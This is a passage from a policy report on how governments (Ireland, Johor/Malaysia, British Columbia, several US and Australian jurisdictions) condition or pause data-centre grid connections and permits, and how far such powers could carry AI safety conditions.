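| Or solar farms that lose 7% of their output | 200 MW ÷ 0.93 | 215 MW |

The two requirements overlap slightly, because the de-rated capacity of the renewables counts towards the requirement for dispatchable plant. If the grid companies credited wind with a tenth of its full capacity, for example, 100 MW of wind farms would count as 10 MW. The dispatchable plant would then have to cover only 40 MVA, which would take about 46 MW of capacity.

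Batteries could replace the plant, but they would have to be much larger. EirGrid gives the example of a 100 MW data centre with 300 MW of storage. At the same ratio, a 50 MW data centre would need 150 MW of batteries, and together they could draw 200 MW while the batteries recharged. That could overload the local lines and lead EirGrid to reject the location.

The developer does not have to own any of these plants, but it must prove that they are available to it. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) requires at least three linked applications: one for the data centre, one for the dispatchable plant and one for the renewables. A director of each generating company must sign a letter confirming the arrangement and stating that the company has not promised the same capacity to another data centre. The developer's directors must also sign declarations.

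EirGrid expects to take about seven and a half months to make an offer if the generators already have their own connection offers, and up to 18 months if they are only starting to apply. The developer then has two months to accept. By that point the data centre needs full planning permission that can no longer be challenged in court. EirGrid will not let the site draw power until the dispatchable plant is ready.

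Finding a location may be harder than paying for the plants. EirGrid considers the greater Dublin region fully constrained, largely because the power plants that accompany new data centres would worsen the region's short-circuit problem. The CRU's main condition therefore helps to rule out the region that has nearly all of Ireland's data centres. Elsewhere, EirGrid thinks Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take 50 to 100 MW, or 150 to 300 MW in total, though probably not before the mid-2030s. This one site would use a sixth to a third of that total.

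If it connected in 2035, EirGrid would first test its compliance with the 80% requirement over the year beginning in 2041.

### What happens to a company that falls short

If a data centre's application to connect doesn't meet the criteria, EirGrid terminates it, and the company must wait at least six months before applying again for the same project. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes that EU law lists the grounds on which grid companies can refuse a connection, and that the applicant is entitled to objective reasons.

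A grid company can reduce a site's maximum import capacity after connecting it. If the renewables for the 50 MVA site covered only 60% of its annual demand, EirGrid could lower the site's capacity to the level at which they would cover 80%, which is 50 × 60 ÷ 80, or 37.5 MVA. The data-centre company would lose a quarter of its electricity and would probably have to leave a quarter of its computers idle. Matheson expects such reductions to be temporary, although the CRU did not say so explicitly.

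A similar rule applies if the dispatchable plant closes or its owner withdraws. The data-centre company must tell EirGrid immediately and apply to reduce its import capacity. It can recover that capacity only once a replacement plant is running.

The grid companies can also make a connection "non-firm", meaning they no longer guarantee the supply and can interrupt it when the network is under strain. As a last resort, EirGrid can end the connection agreement and disconnect the site. A company risks losing its agreement even for failing to submit its annual report on renewables.

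These sanctions are more practical than the all-or-nothing power cut discussed earlier, because a grid company can match the penalty to the size of the failure. But they are untested. An application submitted on 20 May 2026, the day EirGrid published its new process, would not normally lead to an offer before January 2027, and the full renewables requirement cannot apply to any site for at least six years after it connects.

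The sanctions don't apply to most of the industry either. Applications lodged before 12 December 2025 stay under the 2021 criteria, and Ireland already has about 2,000 MW of data centres with connection contracts. These sites come under the new policy only if they ask for more capacity, which EirGrid treats as a new application. The industry is growing quickly, so a fair number of them could come under it over time.

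### The first year of the new policy

In January 2026, a month after the CRU's decision, the government published an action plan for large energy users. Matheson says the plan aims to encourage data centres, partly by placing the largest ones in "green energy parks" near renewable generation, especially from 2030. The CRU had asked for a national plan of this kind. Arthur Cox suggests that the policy's main requirements would fit better in spatial planning than in the grid connection procedure.

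Ireland's electricity supply remains tight. EirGrid warned of "a potentially challenging situation" in meeting demand between 2026 and 2028, according to RTÉ's *EirGrid says power grid facing 'challenging situation' from 2026 to 2028*. It expected data centres, electric vehicles and heat pumps to increase demand, and said new power plants were running late. Requiring data centres to bring their own power plants is a reasonable response, but any plants built as a result will come too late for those years.

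The policy also moves some pressure from the electricity grid to the gas network, since gas is the obvious fuel for a dispatchable plant. The CRU found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The CRU warned in September that Ireland would struggle to find enough gas in extreme cold. Data centres are therefore to get cheaper gas if they accept that their supply may be interrupted.

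The gas terms may work against the electricity condition. The grid needs dispatchable plants most when demand is high, which is likely to include cold spells when gas is short. A plant that lost its gas supply then would be little help unless it had another fuel in storage. EirGrid asks applicants how they will fuel their plants, so it may be able to prevent this.

Judicial review proceedings against the CRU over the policy had already begun when EirGrid published its new process in May. EirGrid warned companies that they would apply under the new rules at their own risk while the case was pending.

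The industry's reaction has become less favourable over the year. The trade group Digital Infrastructure Ireland welcomed the CRU's decision in December 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. After four years of few offers, demanding rules may have looked better than unpredictable ones. By October 2026, the industry was complaining that delays in getting connections "deter data centre developers from investing here", according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). A lobbyist said the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems.

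The delays are real, but there is only weak evidence that they have driven investors away. When EirGrid surveyed the market at the CRU's request, it found interest in another 6,000 MW of data centres, about three times what Ireland has under contract. Expressing interest takes a company almost no effort, so many of these projects would never go ahead. Still, the survey suggests that plenty of companies want to build in Ireland and that the grid is stopping them. The complaint is also about waiting for a connection rather than the cost of the power plants and wind farms.

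### How far this power extends

Ireland's policy is good evidence that a host state can set demanding conditions on a grid connection. The dispatchable plant directly addresses the strain that a data centre puts on the grid. The renewables requirement goes further, because a site with its own gas plant could secure its power supply without renewables. The CRU added this requirement because it must by law take account of renewable energy policy, but it declined to cap emissions because it believed it had no power to do so. Conditions on a grid connection can evidently serve a wider public goal, at least where a statute gives the regulator that goal.

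The policy also suggests how a permit that binds only the operator could influence a developer renting the site. The data centre's agreement gives EirGrid no authority over a wind-farm company, but EirGrid makes the operator produce a signed letter from that company and holds the operator responsible if the arrangement fails. A host state could similarly ask the operator for a letter from an AI developer. Annual reports and adjustable penalties would also be useful for a safety condition, since a site may house many training runs over its lifetime.

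Ireland has much less influence over the most advanced AI. The 150 to 300 MW that EirGrid can offer outside Dublin is at most about a quarter of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and it probably won't be available until the mid-2030s. By then, if Epoch AI's forecast holds, the largest training runs will need far more power than Colossus 2 has today. Ireland could host smaller runs or part of a larger one, but a leading developer would have little reason to accept unwelcome terms for a site of that size.

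EirGrid deals with applications on a first-come, first-served basis, so an applicant has to meet the conditions but gains no advantage by exceeding them. Companies are interested in building at least twenty times as much capacity as EirGrid has identified outside Dublin. This scarcity should help Ireland to bargain, because a host in this position could favour the applicants that offered the most in return.

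None of the conditions concerns what the computers do. An operator would need the same power plant and wind farms whether its customers stored photographs or trained a dangerous model. EirGrid comes closest to asking about AI when it requires applicants to describe how their electricity use will vary, including any rapid fluctuations. It has noted that the demand of AI data centres can swing in ways that might destabilise the grid. An applicant's answer might give some clue as to whether a site was meant for training, but EirGrid uses it only to check the electrical effects.

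The rules on changes of use have the same gap. EirGrid applies the full set of conditions if a company wants to convert another kind of facility into a data centre, but it has no equivalent rule for an existing data centre that switches from ordinary cloud services to training AI models. Such a site could switch without a new application, provided it needed no more power and met the grid's technical standards.

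## Johor's approval rules and restrictions in other places

Singapore stopped approving data centres two years before Ireland did and, like Ireland, did so without passing a law. Companies that could not build in Singapore turned to Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. Johor now has demanding rules of its own, mostly about water.

### Singapore's moratorium and the move to Johor

Singapore's government paused the growth of data centres in 2019 to review their use of land, water and energy. It did not announce the pause at the time. According to BeBeez, a financial news site, companies worked out what had happened when they could no longer get permits. The government acknowledged the moratorium only in late 2020, in a short statement to a newspaper, and approved no new projects until 2022.

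Singapore then reopened applications on a small scale. Companies could apply for 10 to 30 MW each, up to a total of 60 MW a year, as iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reported. New sites also had to be efficient, drawing no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computing equipment. Four applicants won 80 MW between them in 2023.

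Singapore's government awarded another 200 MW of data-centre capacity in August 2026. Koh reports that the four winners, with 50 MW each, beat more than 16 other proposals (*Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, 2026). They promised to get over half of the power for the new capacity from green sources. The government also judged applicants on their plans for advanced AI computing and for research with local partners.

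Singapore has already used scarce capacity to obtain research partnerships, which have nothing to do with the grid or other resources. Ireland cannot do this because it takes applications in order. A host that holds a competition, as Singapore does, could add safety commitments to its criteria without making them compulsory. But 50 MW is far too little for the largest training runs.

The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield (2023) counted over 490 MW under construction or planned in Johor and described it as a spillover from Singapore. An analyst at JLL, another consultancy, said in an article on Publicnow (2023) that the moratorium had a "direct and positive impact" on investment in Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. Gulf Times' *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) puts Johor's gain at $35 billion.

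The timing makes the moratorium's effect harder to judge. In Fortune (2025), the market-data firm DC Byte put Johor's capacity at 10 MW in 2021, two years into the moratorium, and over 1,500 MW in 2024, two years after it ended. The second figure probably includes unfinished sites, because a later estimate put operating capacity at only 1,110 MW in 2026. Most of the growth still came after Singapore had reopened. However, data centres take years to plan and build, and companies still had good reason to look elsewhere because Singapore has awarded only 280 MW since the moratorium, about a quarter of what now operates in Johor.

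AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by a regional economic research office, agrees that the moratorium helped Johor, but also cites cheap electricity, plentiful water, a low risk of earthquakes and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. Most of these advantages apply to the whole country, so a comparison within Malaysia helps isolate the effect of being next to Singapore. The Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, has hosted data centres since the 1990s. In 2024 it had 107 MW of capacity, while Johor had 397 MW, up from almost nothing in 2020.

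Johor's closeness to Singapore's customers, engineers and undersea cables is the obvious explanation for the gap, although land prices may account for part of it. The moratorium probably influenced where companies built, while the worldwide AI boom had more effect on how much they built.

The data centres that Singapore turned away still affect it, because they now draw on a water source that it shares with Johor. Johor has to supply Singapore with water from that source, but Singapore has no say in how the data centres use it.

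### How Johor vets a project

Johor began vetting projects more strictly in 2024. AMRO found that the state rejected about 30% of the applications submitted between June and October that year, largely because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably.

A new application goes through five stages, according to W.Media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* (2025):

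1. an initial screening
2. an evaluation by a technical committee
3. a meeting of the Johor Data Centre Development Coordinating Committee
4. a session of the state planning committee
5. final approval by the local council.

State and federal agencies sit on the coordinating committee. Its chairman, Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, also leads the state's committee on housing and local government, according to The Iskandarian's *Johor Limits Approval of Data Centres*. The review covers water and electricity use, environmental impact, efficiency, fibre-optic connections, cooling technology and alternative sources of water. The state allows new data centres only in designated industrial zones.

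The technical committee checks each project's water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour consumed by its computing equipment. Johor's upper limit is 1.8, the same as Singapore's, according to Bernama's *Johor Data Centre Projects To Undergo Rigorous Assessment Before Approval* (2026).

A site with 100 MW of computing equipment running at full power uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Johor's limit would allow it to use 4.32 million litres of water a day. The table compares this with AMRO's estimate for a data centre of that size and with other standards and technologies.

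| Standard or technology | WUE (litres per kWh) | Water for 100 MW (million litres a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal limit for tax incentives | 2.2 | 5.28 |
| Johor's limit | 1.8 | 4.32 |
| AMRO's estimate | about 1.75 | 4.2 |
| Immersion or direct-to-chip liquid cooling | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

Johor's water limit is not very demanding. A site that used water at the rate AMRO estimates would just meet it, and the best liquid cooling uses less than a ninth of the limit. Some air-cooled designs use water only for toilets and kitchens.

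Johor's second test, whether the area has enough water, is harder to pass. Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, who leads the state's infrastructure committee, said that a site below the limit can still fail this test. *Data Centres Under the Environmental Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, cites figures from the national water regulator for Johor and two other states. Data-centre projects in the three states have requested about 808 million litres a day, but suppliers can realistically provide only about 142 million.

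The technical committee therefore tells developers to look for other sources before relying on drinking water, and has asked some to cool their sites with treated sewage. Bridge Data Centres, for example, built a plant that processes five million litres of sewage effluent a day and could expand to 20 million. W.Media's *Stressing over Johor's 'water stress'* reports that two other companies together supply Johor's data centres with 12 million litres a day from 13 treatment works. At AMRO's rate, the 1,110 MW operating in Johor would need about 47 million litres a day, so reclaimed water could cover a fair part of the demand but not all.

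A developer must also explain where a new site will get its power, and BTW Media reports that renewable power now carries more weight in the approval decision.

The Irish rules let a company calculate much of what it has to build. In Johor, a company can meet the published limit and still not know whether it will get approval, because the decision depends largely on the committee's view of local supplies. Investors dislike this uncertainty, but it gives officials room to negotiate. They can ask one developer for a treatment plant and another for a different cooling system.

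### The ban on "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres

In November 2025, Johor announced that it would stop approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres because they used too much water. A state assembly member had raised concerns about data centres, and complaints about water supply interruptions were increasing every year. Two major disruptions in 2025 affected more than a million people, according to The Star's *Experts* (2026).

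The Uptime Institute, an industry body, devised the tier scale to grade how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails or needs maintenance. The scale does not measure water use. Sites in the bottom two tiers have a single path for power and cooling, while those in the top two have several, according to 3DTested. A second cooling path lets engineers repair the first without shutting the site down, but it does not reduce the amount of water that evaporates.

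A site's tier is a poor substitute for measuring its water use, even if 3DTested is right that higher-tier sites tend to use less because they have better planning and more efficient hardware. Johor would reject an air-cooled Tier 2 site even if it used almost no water, while a large Tier 3 site with cooling towers could pass the efficiency test and use millions of litres a day.

The figures used to justify the ban are also doubtful. Johor's government estimated that a low-tier centre could use up to 50 million litres of water a day, and Mohd Jafni said this was up to 200 times as much as a higher-tier one. The Star's *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, a Bloomberg report, spread both claims internationally. In July 2026, Gulf Times repeated the 50 million figure as fact.

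At AMRO's rate, 50 million litres a day would be enough for about 1,190 MW, more than all the data centres operating in Johor combined. An ordinary low-tier site would usually be small and could not use that much. W.Media gives 200,000 litres a day as typical for a higher-tier site, which at the same rate would be enough for less than 5 MW. The 200-fold difference may come from dividing 40 million, the lower end of the government's estimate, by 200,000. If so, it compares an enormous site with one that is tiny or hardly uses water for cooling, and would have nothing to do with tiers.

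The ban probably excludes few of the projects companies want to build in Johor. Cloud companies generally want their sites to stay on during repairs, so they would choose a higher tier anyway. AI training may be an exception. A short interruption does little harm to a training run, so a developer might accept a cheaper site with less backup equipment. Johor's rule would prevent that, though for reasons unrelated to AI.

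Johor's efficiency limit applies to water use itself, which an inspector can check with a meter. The ban applies to an industry category that officials assumed would match heavy water use. A safety condition that relied on a label could go wrong in the same way as the ban. If a government applied safety rules to every building marketed as an "AI data centre", it would cover many harmless sites and miss a training run in a building with another name.

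### What Johor has approved

Johor had approved 51 projects by November 2025, worth about RM183 billion ($45 billion). EconoTimes' *Johor Homeowner Raises Resale Concern Over Nearby Data-Center Work* (2026) reports a later official count, given in an answer to the state assembly in May 2026.

| Stage | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 17 | 20 |
| Under construction | 11 | 8 |
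| Approved but not yet under construction | 23 | 37 |
| Total | 51 | 65 |

The totals may not be strictly comparable, because the May count treats each plot of land as a separate project. Approval also guarantees little, since more than half of the 65 projects in that count were still being planned and needed further permissions.

The 20 operating sites were using about 920 MW in March 2026. EconoTimes also reports Cushman & Wakefield's estimates for the first half of the year: 1,110 MW operating, 602 MW under construction and another 3,088 MW planned. JLL gives a higher total of about 7,000 MW, including planned sites. If companies built all of that, Johor would have more data-centre capacity than Ireland's government hopes to add by 2040.

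There is little sign that the rules have stopped construction. DayOne, which operates the large Nusajaya site, doubled its bank financing for Johor to RM30 billion (over $7 billion) in October 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). The effects on design are easier to see. China's ZDATA runs its Johor site entirely on treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed cooling circuit. Companies might have done some of this anyway, since other hosts and their own customers also want efficient sites.

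Some investment may be moving again, this time from Johor to Thailand. A director at the property firm Savills said in a Reuters report carried by Gulf Times that he was seeing more interest in Thailand, where companies are building larger campuses. This is weak evidence, because he still considered Johor one of the most stable places for infrastructure and government support.

Local opposition is growing faster than signs of an exodus. Protests over a data-centre complex in southern Johor were the first of their kind in Malaysia. At a meeting in Gelang Patah in February 2026, about 50 people raised concerns about dust and working hours at a construction site. Homeowners in Iskandar Puteri have since complained about noise, and some are thinking of selling their homes, according to AsiaOne's *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents, some consider selling homes* (2026).

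Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, responded to such concerns in late November. Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026) reported that he promised not to sacrifice residents' welfare for investment and named water, energy and the environment as the main considerations in judging applications. He was answering people worried about their water and electricity supplies, and there is no comparable local pressure to ask what the data centres compute.

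### What the federal government controls

Johor's authority over data centres comes mainly from its control of land, which Malaysia's constitution leaves to the states. Local councils grant planning permission. A company also needs several federal approvals, which Johor cannot grant or waive.

| Decision | Authority |
|---|---|
| Planning permission | Local council, after Johor's committees have reviewed the project |
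| Investment in a new or expanded data centre | Malaysian Investment Development Authority (federal) |
| Environmental impact assessment for a larger project | Department of Environment (federal) |
| Tax incentives | Federal government |

Rajah & Tann Asia warn companies against treating planning permission as environmental clearance. A data centre approved by every committee in Johor could therefore still be illegal if it goes ahead without a required environmental assessment. The company would face a fine of up to RM1 million, and those responsible would face up to five years in prison. Directors are personally liable unless they can show that they took proper care.

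The federal government has taken a larger role since 2025. It set up a Data Centre Task Force that February to coordinate policy, and in July it put the Malaysian Investment Development Authority in charge of evaluating and approving all new projects and expansions. Baker McKenzie (2025) found that the authority had no written guidelines for applicants and advised them to ask its staff.

The task force had approved 27 projects worth about RM226 billion by October 2026 (The Star, *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force*, 2026). It had received more than 40 applications that year by mid-September (The Star, *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026*, 2026). The government says it approves projects only if there is enough energy and water for residents and local industry, which largely repeats Johor's test.

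The federal government can also set conditions through tax incentives. AMRO describes allowances that let a new company offset 60% or 100% of its capital spending against tax. To qualify, a data centre must meet federal limits on electricity and water use. The water limit, 2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, is looser than Johor's, so a site could qualify for the tax break and still exceed Johor's limit.

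Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, requires data-centre projects to have 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. The state official responsible told Reuters that these projects had historically done little for the local economy. The local-content requirement is closer to a safety condition than Johor's water rules are, because Selangor is seeking a benefit unrelated to the strain a site puts on local supplies. But it covers the building and its suppliers, not the models that customers train there.

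Federal policy now favours AI data centres. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 24 February 2026 that over the past one to two years the government had limited approvals for data centres unrelated to AI. He said projects that brought advanced technology and AI were "easily approved". He was answering a question about whether a planned AI law would set energy standards, according to W.Media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026).

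The investment authority had published no guidelines, so companies applying during that period may not have known about the preference. WaterTech Online's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits* (2026) described the policy as a halt to all new centres that did not support AI. According to The Star's *Malaysia prioritising high-value Ai data centre, says BMI* (2026), the research firm BMI also understood the policy as approving only larger AI data centres, and expected it to favour well-funded companies.

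The policy is a strange way to save water and electricity because, as former member of parliament Charles Santiago pointed out, AI data centres usually need more power and cooling than conventional ones. In Malaysiakini's *Ex-MP questions PM over govt freeze on approvals for non-AI data centres* (2026), he asked whether the government was regulating consumption or just a label. Favouring AI data centres makes more sense as industrial policy, because if electricity is scarce, the government may want to save it for the industry it considers most valuable.

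This would make it harder for Johor to set safety conditions. It could slow or refuse a project the federal government wanted, but doing so would go against national policy. The federal government is also better placed to make rules about computers. In November 2026 it was considering a law to monitor data-centre operations and their use of advanced chips, because of concern that companies were using Malaysia to get round US export restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

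### Restrictions in other places

In 2022 the Dutch national government barred very large new data centres, defined as those both covering more than 10 hectares and drawing at least 70 MW, except in two northern municipalities that already hosted large ones. The main trigger was public anger over a huge campus that Meta planned on farmland at Zeewolde. Meta dropped the project that year after local and parliamentary opposition, so the restriction was not the only cause.

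The Dutch rule exempts smaller data centres, and a company can avoid it by constructing a compact building. But its size threshold would be a useful starting point for a safety condition. The largest training runs already draw more than 100 MW, so a rule for sites above 70 MW would cover most of the sites where a company could carry out such a run by itself. It would also cover many large sites that never train a model.

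American restrictions are much more numerous. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that 127 other US jurisdictions had similar measures when New York began its moratorium in July 2026. Energy costs were the main concern. Opponents and officials blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in the whole of 2025. The projects were worth about $130 billion, but that figure includes delays as well as cancellations, so it doesn't show how much construction the country lost.

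In October 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek, who had already banned data-centre projects involving state land, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits for data centres. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a de facto moratorium. The land ban could affect only projects that needed state property, but the permit pause can also delay projects on private land. The pause is too recent to show whether companies will wait, redesign their sites or build in another state.

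Queensland's freeze is much narrower. *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash* (Stafford, 2026) reports that the Australian state stopped work on one proposal, for what would be the country's biggest data centre, so that officials could study its effects. The freeze followed local opposition and should end around the end of January 2027. So far it has only delayed the project. A similar pause could give a government time to commission a safety review, but 60 days would be short for an authority that had to find AI experts first.

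In November 2026 a New South Wales parliamentary committee voted six to one to remove a proposed state moratorium on data centres from its report, and by the same margin to remove a call for a national one. Abigail Boyd, the committee's chair, cast the only vote to keep them. The committee had been examining the strain that clusters of data centres put on water and infrastructure. The state has about 90 of Australia's 312 data centres and assesses them one at a time, which can hide their combined effect.

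The committee instead recommended changes to how companies build. EconoTimes' *NSW Panel Urges Water-Cost Reform, Drops Two Moratorium Proposals* (2026) reports that the committee wants developers to pay the cost of supplying their sites with water, including any new infrastructure, and to match their electricity use with renewable power every hour. The Irish rule measures renewable power over a year. The committee also wants a public register of proposed and approved sites that lists their expected electricity and water use.

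None of this has changed a project yet, because the recommendations do not bind the government, which has until 5 February 2027 to respond. The register would cost little compared with the other proposals. The state could also use it to identify sites large enough for a major training run, although the listed information would not show whether one was taking place.

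## Permissions that depend on what the computers do

Ireland's and Johor's rules apply to a data centre whatever its customers compute. For cryptocurrency mining, several governments have made a power connection or an air permit depend on the computation itself. Mining means using computers to solve mathematical problems that validate cryptocurrency transactions, in return for new cryptocurrency. The mining rules are the best precedent for permits that depend on what the computers do, and British Columbia now applies the same approach to AI.

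### Refusing power to miners

British Columbia gets about 95% of its electricity from BC Hydro, a company the province owns. By 2022 BC Hydro was receiving more requests for power from cryptocurrency miners than ever. Together the miners would have used 16 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 1.5 million homes, in a province where BC Hydro serves 2 million. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025), BC Hydro had forecast a surplus until about 2031 and was counting on it to replace fossil fuels, but the forecast left out the miners. The company also feared that their demand would raise prices for everyone else.

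In December 2022 the provincial cabinet ordered the energy regulator to release BC Hydro for 18 months from its duty to connect new cryptocurrency-mining projects. The order named four large projects, and the regulator carried it out within a week, without a hearing. The government could identify the miners from their own applications, because BC Hydro had sent the energy ministry details of the pending requests in October.

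The court also mentions earlier restrictions in Manitoba and Quebec. New York and Norway approached the problem differently.

| Place | Instrument | What it covered | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Regulator's suspension in 2019, then new supply rules | Connections for mining | Electricity for other customers | Higher prices and a cap on miners' total supply |
| Manitoba | Government suspension, November 2022 | New grid connections for mining | Electricity for other customers | A pause while the province reviewed its rules |
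| New York | State law, November 2022 | Air permits for fossil-fuel plants that directly power "proof-of-work" mines | Climate targets | A two-year halt to new permits |
| British Columbia | Cabinet order, December 2022 | New and pending mining projects | Supply and prices | A pause of 18 months, later extended to the end of 2025 |
| Norway | Government plan, June 2025 | New data centres that mine by the most power-hungry methods | Saving electricity for other uses | A proposal for a temporary ban |

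New York's law had the narrowest definition. It applied only to burning fossil fuels to power proof-of-work mining, the method Bitcoin uses, in which computers compete by making enormous numbers of guesses. The law did not cover cryptocurrencies that work in other ways, or mines that bought their power from the grid.

Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to recognise because miners mostly use chips designed for that single calculation. An inspector could identify it from the chips without seeing any data. The same AI chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run a scientific simulation, so an inspector could learn much less from looking at them.

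### Conifex's challenge

Conifex Timber, a forestry and power company, had applied to BC Hydro for two computing sites of 150 MW each, Salmon Valley and Ashton Creek. It planned to start with cryptocurrency mining and add other kinds of computing later. The cabinet's order named both sites. Conifex challenged the order in court, lost in February 2024 and lost again on appeal in March 2025.

Conifex's main argument was that a public utility gets a monopoly and in return must serve everyone without "undue discrimination", so refusing customers because of how they use electricity breaks that bargain. Conifex added that other customers would lose nothing, since it would pay for its own connection.

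Some old cases supported Conifex. In 1907 Canada's Supreme Court rejected a by-law that charged distilleries more for water than other businesses. In 1951 an Ontario court struck down by-laws that cut off water to an animal-waste rendering plant in response to public objections to its emissions.

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia decided that neither case settled the matter. A utility may treat customers differently if they use electricity in a distinctive way that affects costs or supply, and cryptocurrency mines do, because they run almost without a break. At 95% of full power, Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site. Even if Conifex paid for the connection, BC Hydro might still have to spend money on new supply and charge everyone more.

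The court also accepted that the cabinet may direct the regulator for policy reasons that the regulator could not consider by itself, as long as the order fits the objectives of the Utilities Commission Act. The judges thought the cabinet could reasonably understand those objectives to be meeting the public's energy needs safely, reliably, fairly and in line with the government's energy policy. They did not assess whether the pause was wise.

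The first justification does not help a government worried about AI safety, since a careful training run and a reckless one can use the same amount of electricity. The second gives a cabinet more discretion, but it still depends on a law about energy. The rendering plant case closely resembles the AI case, because the town was using its water supply to deal with a harm unrelated to water. The town's governing statute allowed disconnection only for unpaid bills, but a legislature could write a broader one.

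The judge who first heard Conifex's case said that a complete moratorium, unlike a pause, would need legislation. In May 2024 British Columbia's legislature passed a broader law that gave the cabinet an express power to regulate electricity service to cryptocurrency miners. The cabinet used this power on 28 June, the day the first pause ran out, and again named Conifex's two sites.

By then Conifex had already told BC Hydro, in May 2024, that the sites would serve AI and machine-learning customers instead, and that its applications could otherwise stay the same. BC Hydro replied that it might be unable to restore the projects' places in the queue, and the appeal judges left that dispute to the regulator. The case shows a weakness in rules based on purpose, because Conifex wanted the same power at the same sites and changed only the declared use. A government that restricts one kind of computing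 should expect applicants to describe their projects as another kind, and some of those descriptions will be true.

### British Columbia's separate allocation for AI

The province's next law, Bill 31, passed in November 2025, lets the government regulate electricity service for storing and processing data, including data for AI, and for making hydrogen for export. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) explains that these industries want a lot of power quickly but bring the province limited benefits compared with electrifying mines or gas plants.

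AI and data-centre projects of 10 MW or more must now compete for electricity in British Columbia. The province has set aside up to 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres over two years, with another 200 MW for hydrogen in a later round. BC Hydro no longer has to serve an existing applicant that loses, unless its project had reached an advanced stage. BC Hydro says Conifex's two sites were at a very early stage when the pause began, so calling them AI projects would probably not exempt them from competing today.

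BC Hydro scores the bids on price and on their economic, community, environmental and "data sovereignty" benefits, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Mining, forestry, manufacturing and liquefied natural gas projects do not have to compete. BC Hydro limits each site to 145 MW and requires bidders to pay at least 10% more than the normal price for electricity (*Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand*, 2026). A bidder can improve its chances by offering a higher price or by agreeing to deeper cuts in its supply when the grid is short of power.

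The data-sovereignty criterion is the most interesting one for AI safety because it concerns the protection and control of Canadian data, which has no obvious connection with the supply of electricity. Singapore similarly asks for research partnerships. A province that can award points for how a project handles data could presumably also award them for a developer's safety testing, though Bill 31 was not written with that in mind. The province would gain influence over fairly modest sites, since the 145 MW limit is less than an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Winning also only lets a project move on to the normal connection process.

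BC Hydro's competition also covers conversions, so someone who buys a factory with a 50 MW connection and wants to turn it into a data centre has to enter it. If a building contains both an AI data centre and a vertical farm, only the data centre's share counts, and the applicant works out the split.

The distinction between AI and other data centres will be harder to enforce. A project selected in British Columbia's 100 MW category might later switch to AI, as Meta did at Prometheus, and its electricity meter readings alone would not prove the change. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* gave mid-September 2026 as the target for notifying applicants of the result, so the province has had little time to find out whether its categories work.

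### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The US proposal that goes furthest in this direction is the moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. Sanders's text defines an AI data centre by either its use or its equipment. A site qualifies if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it is above 20 MW and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or brings cooling liquid to the hardware.

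An inspector could apply the equipment test without knowing anything about the software. A 30 MW weather-forecasting centre with liquid cooling would count as an AI data centre even if it never ran an AI model. A 200 MW site with air-cooled, 15-kilowatt racks would count only if someone showed that it was used for AI at scale, and the bill gives no figure for "scale". The test covers far more than frontier training, because its 20 MW threshold is well below what the largest training runs draw.

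The definition also combines connected sites under common ownership, so a company could not escape by dividing a campus into 19 MW buildings.

The halt to building and upgrading would apply to projects already under construction as soon as the bill became law. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but the halt would probably also stop companies from installing newer chips, because the bill's definition of a data centre includes its equipment.

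The moratorium would last until Congress passed the laws that the bill requires and expressly lifted it. These laws would have to set up the federal review of AI products, protect jobs, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Future data centres would have to create union jobs, take no subsidies, avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and win the consent of affected communities.

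That last requirement is for laws that let host communities "approve or reject" a data centre, and the bill doesn't limit their reasons. An English council can refuse permission only on planning grounds, but an American town with this power might be able to refuse a site because it feared the models a company would train there. Congress would still have to write the law, and could easily add limits.

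The bill would also require the energy secretary to publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, covering finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and jobs. The reports would not have to mention which models a company was training or how it tested them. To check compliance, the secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas, demand written answers and make future permits depend on obeying the rules. In some cases these powers might extend to the computation itself, since an official deciding whether a site was used for AI at scale would need to ask what its computers were doing.

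### What the bill would leave alone

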